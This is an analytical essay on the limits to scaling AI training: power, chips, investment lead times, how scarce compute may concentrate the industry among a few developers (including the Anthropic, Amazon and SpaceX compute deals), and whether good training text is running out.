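The later forecast gives more weight to investment, which it treats as a key uncertainty, and considers the technical obstacles surmountable until 2030. It is also more optimistic about synthetic data. Developers could use up the public stock of human text before 2027, but training a model to reason needs much less of it. Training DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 turned an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of generated tokens. Whether such data can replace human text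 in every subject remained uncertain.

The power forecast rose from 6 GW to about 10 GW, even though the compute forecast fell. One likely reason is the length of training runs. In 2024 Epoch AI expected runs to become three times as long by 2030, which would have spread the same work over more months and so needed less power. By 2025, reports suggested that the largest runs had settled at about two months. A developer that trains for too long risks losing to one that starts later with better chips and methods.

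Epoch AI also found little public evidence that the scaling laws were failing, but it was convinced that the inputs were becoming harder to supply. The case for continued scaling therefore depends on developers expanding supply, substituting other inputs, or using less input for each unit of output.

### Building more and substituting

A developer that can afford AI chips can probably also afford to build power plants for them. In Epoch AI's 2024 figures, an H100 chip cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Building a gas plant for it and running the plant during training would add up to $6,000, or 20% of the chip's price. By 2030 the addition would be about 40%, because computing power per dollar was rising faster than the energy efficiency of chips.

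Getting the power on time is harder. New transmission lines typically took about ten years to build, and the average wait to connect a new power plant to the US grid had recently reached five years. Epoch AI therefore didn't assume that developers could build as much as they were willing to pay for.

Companies can avoid some of these waits by using substitutes for the scarce input. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites near gas plants with spare capacity, from Illinois to Georgia. Each site processes part of every batch, and the sites combine their results over 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen training by at most 5%. If so, the owner of a rare 10 GW site can't charge much more than the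 owners of several ordinary sites would charge together. A single site is still simpler to run, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses where they can get them.

Compute can also substitute for data, because an existing model can generate text to train a new one. Suppose the existing model has N parameters and the new one is trained with ten times the compute. The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N operations per token. The existing model normally uses 2N operations to generate a token, or 20N if it uses ten times as much compute to produce better text. Generating the data then takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total doubles. If compute grows fourfold a year, the doubling delays the new model by about six months.

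Epoch AI published this calculation in 2024 and called it very speculative. The calculation assumes that ten times the work makes the old model's text as good as a larger model's. If developers can't reliably tell good text from bad, the quality may level off however much they spend.

### How fast efficiency must improve

The remaining response is to use less of each input. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* includes a model of what this can achieve. A developer uses the same physical resources every year, but the compute it gets from them doubles β times a year. After t years, its accumulated compute has grown by a factor of

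1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β × ln 2)

Reducible loss is proportional to this number raised to the power −κ, where a larger κ means a steeper scaling curve. The paper sets κ at 0.063, so halving the reducible loss takes 60,000 times as much compute. The steeper curve in *Meek Models* has an exponent of 0.155, so halving the loss takes 88 times as much. The table gives the time needed to halve the reducible loss on each curve.

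| Efficiency doublings a year | Basis for the rate | κ = 0.063 | κ = 0.155 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No improvement | 60,000 years | 87 years |
| 0.5 | Moore's law | 29 years | 10 years |
| 0.75 | Image-recognition algorithms, 2012 to 2019 | 20 years | 7 years |
| 4.1 | Price of running a model of fixed quality, 2022 to 2024 | 4 years | 2 years |

The last rate is for using models, so it is weak evidence about training. But the table does show why efficiency gains have to keep compounding, since without them even the steeper curve takes most of a century.

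The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, somewhat faster than Moore's law, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026). Combined with the 1.57-fold annual gain from better data and model designs that Patel and Han measured in small models, this gives 2.3-fold growth a year, or 1.2 doublings. With no increase in spending, reducible loss would then fall by about 5% a year on the flatter curve and 12% on the steeper one. For loss to fall 10% a year on the flatter curve, compute would have to grow 5.3-fold a year, so spending would also have to grow 2.3-fold a year.

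Greater efficiency lets developers do more with the available chips and power, but it may not end a shortage of either. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI, where compute was getting much cheaper but use was growing faster, so total spending kept rising.

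### Feasible and profitable

The 2024 study left open whether anyone would want to pay for a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations. If a $200 billion cluster earns too little, developers could stop scaling even if plenty of power and chips are available.

Epoch AI replies in *AI in 2030* that the leading developers' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if that continued. AI that greatly raised productivity across the economy would be worth trillions. The investment could therefore pay off, but this argument relies on extrapolating revenue in the same way as compute. Investors have so far accepted it. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

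Part of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's compute, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and grew fourfold a year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep growing fourfold only if the whole industry did. Industry investment, already close to $1 trillion a year, would then have to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, it expects compute growth to slow but not stop abruptly, since even flat spending on chips would add to the stock for years.

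### Limits that bind together

Calculating the limits separately can make them look easier to avoid than they are, because developers who solve the power problem soon reach the limit on chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of the largest training run that chip supply could support was 4.5 times the size of the run it forecast, so unlimited power would allow only about one more year of fourfold growth.

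Easing one shortage can also worsen another. Synthetic data reduces the need for human text but uses more chips and power. Sparse models save compute by using only some of their parameters for each token, but *Slowdown After 2028* points out that they use data less efficiently. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that typical sparse models might exhaust the available data with a tenth of the compute or less, but it left this effect out of its estimates.

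The study did allow for some connections that make expansion easier. It assumed that chip production and power capacity would tend to grow together, because a company that orders more chips also orders more power, and that developers would train for longer if either was short. A defender of the view can add that the penalties are limited. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, doubling the compute for synthetic data would delay progress by six months, and a tenfold loss from sparse models would delay it by 20 months, though developers would choose such models only if the savings outweighed the loss. Together, the two delays would come to about two years.

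### Projects that take longer to build

The lead-time argument challenges that condition. According to Edelman and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year between planning a model and releasing it. Epoch AI, which published the article, gives these estimates:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
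| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors will probably pay for a thousandfold expansion in stages, waiting to see what each stage earns before deciding on the next. If each stage is ten times as large as the last, compute grows 3.2-fold a year when a stage takes two years, 2.2-fold when it takes three, and 1.6-fold when it takes five. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if the trend at the time continued, but around 2035 after allowing for lead times.

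*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's projection of its compute to forecast how a slowdown could affect the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. In one case, agents that can finish month-long tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the past trend would suggest.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that developers ran short of chips for training runs much larger than GPT-4's. GPT-4 used about 25,000 chips, while a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 newer ones, a large part of OpenAI's stock. Meanwhile, researchers found cheaper ways to improve performance. Transformer calls the result "a pause, not a halt". This fits the view that scarcity delays scaling, but it also shows that a delay can be long enough to change what developers build.

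Edelman and Ho acknowledge several ways to reduce lead times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could speed up construction. Training runs can also grow faster than a developer's total compute for a year or two if the developer moves chips from other work. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one.

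A long lead time slows growth only if investors wait for the results of one project before ordering the next. If they order a larger data centre every year while earlier ones are still under construction, compute can keep growing quickly even when each project takes five years. This raises the risk of building too much, because investors commit to several data centres before they know what the first one earns.

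So far investors seem willing to take that risk. Large US data centres take about 2.1 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, according to Epoch AI, which tracks them using satellite images, permits and company statements. That is close to the estimate in the table, but it leaves out most of the planning, so the true lead time is longer. Yet OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year by November 2026, up from 2.2-fold when the lead-time article came out. The longest delays in the table, for new chip factories, apply at $300 billion, several times the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said the company would spend on compute in 2026.

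## The view that scarcity and scale concentrate the industry

On this view, the largest AI developers secure scarce inputs early, and their rivals bear most of the delays and high prices. Large developers can also spread training costs over more customers, which adds to their advantage. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of competition among developers of general-purpose AI models, presents the economists' case for both effects.

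### Why a growing market might support fewer developers

A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each area of use, and a low cost for each answer. The same model can check computer code, edit text and plan holidays, so the developer can earn money in many industries from one training run.

Korinek and Vipra argue that rising costs push the market towards natural monopoly, because a market of a given size can then support fewer firms. Spending on compute for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. Several developers can still survive despite economies of scale if the market is large enough.

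If developers together earn $10 billion a year above their running costs, and each must spend $1 billion a year on training to stay competitive, the market can support ten developers. If training costs then triple every year while earnings double, it can support six after one year, four after two and only one after four. If earnings quadruple instead, the number rises to 13 after one year. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. The example assumes that every developer must match the leaders' spending, which Goldstein and Salib dispute in their argument about fast followers.

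Early leaders had also, in Korinek and Vipra's words, "preempted scarce assets", meaning compute, private data and skilled staff. These advantages reinforce each other, since researchers prefer employers with enough compute for ambitious work, and a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away. Data was becoming harder to collect. By 2024, 79% of US news sites blocked the programs OpenAI used to gather text from the web, while large technology companies still had the searches, emails and videos on their own services.

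However, companies can lose staff more easily than chips. Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Who will provide AI to the world?*, pointed out in 2023 that former employees of OpenAI and Google had already founded Anthropic, Cohere and Adept. They still thought concentration was possible, even if returns to scale were already diminishing. Nobody knew how much the next increase in scale would be worth, and only companies with a lot of capital could afford to find out.

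A lead might also grow because developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the one with the best internal model may build the next model faster. Korinek and Vipra say this could leave rivals further and further behind, provided that progress doesn't become harder too quickly. They put less weight on network effects, because one person gains little when another starts using the same chatbot.

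### Fierce competition in 2024

The market looked competitive in November 2024. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large technical lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. OpenAI's best model would have beaten the fourth-ranked developer's in only about 58% of comparisons. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

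OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Many observers thought developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this pricing to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer.

Prices that low leave nothing to pay for training, so they may not last. Korinek and Vipra note that many online platforms went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. They also suspect that rising costs contributed to several deals in 2024, including one in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI. Still, OpenAI's early hold on chips and staff did not stop 16 developers from quickly passing GPT-4. The case for concentration therefore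 depends on inputs becoming scarcer, or on leaders securing them more effectively than OpenAI did.

### How a shortage becomes a rival's problem

When every developer buys chips at the same price, a shortage raises everyone's costs. Pre-emption, or securing an input before rivals can, changes who bears the shortage.

A long contract gives one buyer a prior claim on scarce compute. Suppose developers expect 100 units of compute next year, and the leader has a contract for 60 of them. If construction delays cut the supply by 20%, to 80 units, the leader still gets 60 and its rivals get 20, half of the 40 they expected. The contract can also fix the price. If the leader agreed to pay $4 a unit and the market price rises to $8, a rival without a contract pays twice as much as the leader.

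Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in the revised prospectus for its share sale that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

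In this case, the company paying the higher price was Anthropic, one of the leaders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had planned for tenfold growth but revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). So any developer that orders too little capacity pays the higher price, whatever its size. A large developer is better protected only if it can afford to order more than it expects to need.

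A cheap contract also doesn't necessarily lower the leader's cost of serving customers. If the leader pays 4 for a unit it could rent out for 8, using the unit still means giving up 8 in rent. The contract gives it a windfall of 4 but no new reason to cut its prices. Rivals suffer if the leader spends the windfall on better models, or if the contract forbids it to rent out the unit.

Prepayment can secure capacity before it is built. A supplier needs money to build a data centre and will favour a customer that pays in advance or promises to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A smaller developer might offer the same price per chip and still have to wait, because lenders don't trust it to keep paying.

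In most of the public examples, the buyer promises to pay later rather than paying cash in advance. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). By June 2026 it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, but had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the builders can raise money because Anthropic has promised to pay them.

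A developer that owns an input avoids the supplier's profit margin and decides who else can use the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Google, which designs its own AI chips, owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Korinek and Vipra worry that such owners could shut rivals out, but add that combining supplier and developer in one company may lower prices by removing a margin.

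An owner can sometimes gain more by renting capacity to a rival than by refusing. Suppose it would earn 10 from renting, and the rival would use the capacity to take 6 of the owner's profit from AI. The owner does better to rent. If the rival would take 15, the owner does better to refuse, but only if the rival can't rent from someone else. Google, the largest owner, has so far chosen to rent to its main rivals. It assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

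A developer that can borrow at a lower interest rate pays less for the same equipment. One that borrows $10 billion for chips at 6% and repays it in equal instalments over five years pays about $2.4 billion a year, while one that borrows at 15% pays $3.0 billion. If a shortage doubles the price of chips, both payments double, and the gap between them grows from $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year.

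Large partners can help a developer borrow cheaply. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes about $35 billion of debt for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease. The chipmaker Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion of loans will fund data centres that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent, and Google similarly guarantees the rent. A small developer without such partners would probably have to pay lenders more, if it could borrow at all. Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He had an interest in saying so, because his company SpaceX competes with those companies for tenants.

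These commitments can also hurt the leader, because pre-empting rivals on this scale pays off only if demand stays high. If the market price of compute falls to 2, a developer with a contract at 4 pays twice as much as a newcomer. According to the revised prospectus, Anthropic's commitments of every kind come to about $895.4 billion, roughly 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. They run over many years, and about $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be cancelled. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of the company's customers can reduce their use with little or no notice.

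### How much compute the leaders use

If pre-emption is working, the leading developers' share of the world's compute should be rising. A tentative estimate by Epoch AI from May 2026 counts the compute that developers use, including what they rent, in H100-equivalents.

OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 GW of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. The three companies' total is about 3.4 million, though Epoch AI allows for up to 4 million.

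Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but not all were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in use and the three developers had 21% of them; if it takes six months, the figures are about 12 million and 28%. Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 30%. Counting the compute that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers could add up to 5 percentage points. Google and Meta owned another third of the world total, but their leading AI divisions perhaps used only half of that.

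Most of the world's AI compute was therefore doing something else, such as choosing posts for social media feeds, running open-weight models or generating images. This gave the leading developers room to grow faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together keep to these rates from a share of 20%, as in Epoch AI's illustration, their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year and doubles in

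ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years

The table follows the calculation for five years and adds the compute left for everyone else.

| Year | World total | Two leaders | Leaders' share | Everyone else | Growth of everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 220 | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 580 | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 1,420 | 2.4-fold |
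| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 2,980 | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 3,820 | 1.3-fold |

Everyone else's compute grows every year, but by only 28% in the fifth. Before the end of the sixth year, sustaining the leaders' growth rate would take more compute than exists. From then on, the leaders can grow no faster than the industry, even if they use all of its compute.

To keep growing fourfold a year even then, the leaders would need manufacturers to supply four times as much new compute each year. According to Epoch AI, a dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing power in AI chips each year, so spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 / 1.3). Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, around a quarter of the world's current yearly output. Even if computing power per dollar kept growing at the 49% a year seen since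 2023, spending would reach about $19 trillion. Without an economic boom large enough to pay for that, the leaders' growth has to slow.

The timing is sensitive to small differences in growth. If the leaders grow 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share takes 4.5 years to double. OpenAI's plans imply some slowing, since its target for 2027 requires data centre power to grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

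A larger share of compute also doesn't mean an equally large share of the AI market. Some of the compute that the leaders gain would otherwise have run social media feeds, which don't compete with their products. The calculation also treats OpenAI and Anthropic as a pair, although they compete with each other.

Diminishing returns would reduce the effect on quality. Suppose the two leaders split their 84% equally, and four rivals split the remaining 16% equally. Each leader then has nearly 11 times as much compute as each rival. On the curve in *Meek Models*, a model trained with 11 times the compute has about 31% less reducible loss, which is a real advantage but much smaller than the difference in compute. The advantage matters more if customers pay for long tasks, where small differences in error rates add up, or if the leaders use the extra compute to serve customers their rivals have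 to turn away.

### Rent for the owner, capacity for the leader

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre xAI had built in Memphis. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, kept a newer site, Colossus 2, for xAI's own models. Axios reported that the lease would give Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. The price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both sites, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

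The rent was high. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, which contains up to 230,000 chips, cost $12.9 billion. The lease covered about 325,000 chips. At the same cost per chip, the equipment and buildings would have cost about $18 billion, which 15 months of rent would cover. Recovering the actual cost would probably take longer, because SpaceX also has running costs and the chips at Colossus 2 are newer.

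The lease illustrates an objection that goes back to Ricardo, who argued that landlords capture the gains from scarce land. When compute is scarce, its owners may take most of the profit, rather than the AI developers who rent it. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5 billion. SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company that quarter, driven by its AI business (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to short-term compute and to charges for matching donations.

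This weakens the claim that scarcity makes leading developers rich. It is weaker evidence that the number of developers will stay high, because a leader can pay most of its profit to a landlord and still win customers whom smaller rivals lack the capacity to serve.

Renting also allows a developer to compete without owning data centres. Even Google rents from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). If rivals supply each other, a developer that missed the early contracts can still get chips by paying more.

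The lease of Colossus 1, which held around two-fifths of xAI's compute at the end of 2025, moved compute from a smaller developer to a larger one. The lease therefore concentrated the use of chips, though their ownership stayed the same.

A richer rival outbidding xAI is only part of the explanation. SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), so the site may have been worth less to xAI than its size suggests. Epoch AI also reported that xAI aimed to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, at least twice what the company had at the end of 2025. The rent could help pay for that expansion.

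Rented capacity is also less secure than long contracts make it appear, because a supplier with the right to cancel can easily replace its customer during a shortage. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period, which ends in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US securities regulator it could easily find other customers because frontier AI compute was so scarce.

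### New suppliers and old contracts

High prices give other companies a reason to enter the market for compute, as Korinek and Vipra concede. They add that governments were also paying for new chip factories, with more than $50 billion in the United States and €43 billion in the European Union. Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for data centre graphics chips, the main type used for AI, in early 2024. But by the end of 2025, Anthropic was using Amazon's own chips, equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, at a single site in Indiana. If suppliers keep entering, today's scarcity profits are what Marshall called quasi-rents, and new capacity will reduce them.

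New suppliers help small developers only if they have capacity left to sell. Many can't borrow until a large customer commits to buying from them, so the leading developers can claim much of the new supply before it exists. Anthropic has agreements with the newer cloud companies Nscale and Lambda as well as with Amazon and Google. Some of this supply may never become available, since $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda can't secure the lease for its site.

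Developers can secure some inputs for longer than others. Anthropic's power deals run for up to 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub. A developer that misses one generation of chips can order the next, which will probably do more per dollar, but one that misses a site with a good grid connection may have to wait for a new power line or build somewhere worse.

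## Whether good training data are running out

Any number of AI developers can train on the same text without using it up. Economists call such goods nonrival. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2018) contrasts a kilogram of rice, which is gone once eaten, with the human genome or a million labelled images, which every firm could use at the same time.

A developer can run out of training data because it has already used everything useful, in which case its rivals soon reach the same limit. It can also run out because data owners close access, which gives an advantage to any developer they still let in.

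In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm's output is its labour multiplied by D^η, where D is the data it uses and η is between about 0.03 and 0.14. Doubling the workers doubles output, because each of them can use all the data, while doubling the data adds only 2% to 10%. But if ten firms with equally useful data pooled everything, each would have ten times as much, and output would rise by 7% to 38% without anyone collecting more data. These values of η describe ordinary firms before large language models, so data probably matter more to an AI developer. Firms may still refuse to share, because competitors that know more about a firm's business are more likely to replace it.

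### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply is in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere. It starts from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives some 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median estimate of 510 trillion.

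| Source | Tokens, in trillions | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| All pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| The whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 | |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 | |

Much of this text is poor or repetitive. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10% to 40% of it without making their models noticeably worse. But developers can train on the good text several times, which multiplies its value by three to five in the forecast. If a fifth of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens are good enough and repetition multiplies their value by four, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens, close to the paper's own estimate.

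The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in

ln(400 / 10) / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years

This agrees with the paper's median date of 2028. The paper's full range is 2026 to 2032, or a year or so earlier if developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

Errors in the estimated stock of good text move the projected exhaustion date less than one might expect. Twice as much good text would delay exhaustion by only about nine months, and ten times as much would delay it by less than three years. The date also depends on how fast demand grows. Across the paper's 95% interval for past growth, from 1.9-fold to 3-fold a year, the stock would last between 3.3 and 5.9 years.

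The forecast range had begun by December 2026, but the forecast is hard to check directly because some developers, such as those of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, never reported how much text they used. Compute allows a rough check. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast implies that the largest training runs at the time used about 10^26 operations. After another year of fourfold growth, a run would use 4 × 10^26 operations and need about 37 trillion tokens under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With the heavier use of text that Villalobos and colleagues consider reasonable, it would need about 82 trillion.

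Both numbers are well below 400 trillion. The data a run needs double when compute quadruples, so the two numbers would reach the effective stock around early 2030 and early 2029 respectively. Developers had therefore probably not exhausted public text at the end of 2026, although sparse models need more data and could exhaust it sooner than those dates. The larger run would already use most of the roughly 100 trillion good tokens available without repetition.

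According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the supply of web text grows by only about 3% each year, while the compute developers use to train models on it grows fourfold.

Training data in some subjects and languages will run short much sooner than data from the web as a whole. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English as acutely scarce. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. At 1.3% of the indexed web, Chinese text would be about 7 trillion tokens before filtering. Chinese developers can also train on English text, but it doesn't cover what people write about only in Chinese.

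### Reading the same text again

Until a few years ago, developers usually trained large language models on each text only once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of repeating text. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and varied how much of the text was new while keeping the total compute fixed. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on a single pass over 178 billion different tokens. They trained another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher.

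From these runs they fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated text is worth. If a developer has U tokens and repeats them r times after the first reading, the fresh equivalent is

U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))]

| Times the model reads the text | Worth in fresh text | Average worth of a repeated token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 × U | |
| 2 | 2.0 × U | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 0.91 |
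| 16 | 10.5 × U | 0.63 |
| 40 | 14.9 × U | 0.36 |
| No limit | 16 × U | 0 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much new text, but in this formula no amount of repetition is better than having 16 times as much text. Code can also add to the supply, because models trained on half Python code and half ordinary text did no worse on language tasks than models trained only on text. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore suggest doubling the data with code and training on all of it four times, which gives eight times as many tokens of about the same value.

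In newer measurements, repeated text loses value sooner than the 2023 formula predicts. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on fresh and repeated text, then worked out how much fresh text would have produced the same loss as each run on repeated text. For example, if two readings of 1 billion tokens do as well as one reading of 1.9 billion, a repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. On a second reading, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. But the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four to five readings in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten readings at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, that doesn't happen until about the 25th reading.

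Part of the disagreement comes from runs in which repeating the training text made the model worse. The older formula can't describe such runs, and Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff and colleagues left most of them out when fitting it. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the comparable repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. With 1 billion different tokens, the model predicted to have the lowest loss had 297 million parameters and trained for 5.6 passes. Using more compute for a larger model or more passes raised the predicted loss.

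If five passes through the data are the practical limit and a repeated token is worth half a fresh one, repetition multiplies the stock by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, the bottom of the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. If demand doubles every year, the data run out only about five months sooner with a multiplier of 3 than with 4.

### Using compute to save data

The ceiling in these experiments also depends on how developers train. A model trained too many times on the same small text begins to memorise it, which doesn't help with new text. Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With standard methods, they reached a loss of about 3.75 at best, and larger models or more passes over the data eventually raised the loss.

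The simplest improvement was stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the limit further, and combining this with larger models lowered it to an estimated 3.17. Even with repetition, standard methods would need 5.17 times as much data to match that.

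The factor of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best system Kim and colleagues trained, a group of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. The group had 7 billion parameters in total, whereas the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would suggest 10 million. Running such a group also takes a lot of compute, but a single small model can keep most of the benefit. When Kim and colleagues used eight models with 300 million parameters each to train one model of the same size, it kept 83% of the improvement.

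A related method trains the model to predict the next token while some earlier tokens are hidden. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that adding this to strong weight decay has the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much data. Each training step takes more compute, because the model processes both the original text and the version with hidden tokens.

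If the data requirement doubles every year, a 5.17-fold saving would delay a shortage by about 2.4 years. That may be long enough to find other sources, but the evidence comes from very small experiments. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/60,000 of the good text on the indexed web. They expect the savings to persist at larger scales because the fitted curves have similar slopes. That is a reasonable guess, but a long extrapolation.

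The method may help sooner in narrow subjects. Starting from an existing language model, Kim and colleagues trained a group of eight models on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The group scored slightly higher on mathematics tests than a single model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens. A developer with a small collection of specialist text may therefore be able to get much more out of it than its size suggests.

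### Text that models write

The supply of generated text is practically unlimited. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The cost of generating each token doesn't rise with volume. But useful tokens may still become more expensive, because a model that writes from what it learned in training will often repeat itself.

Training on AI-generated text can degrade a model, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose a correct but unusual expression appears in 1% of sentences. A sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it. A new model trained only on that sample can't learn the expression, so it won't appear in the next model's training data either. Over several generations, the text becomes more uniform and less like human writing.

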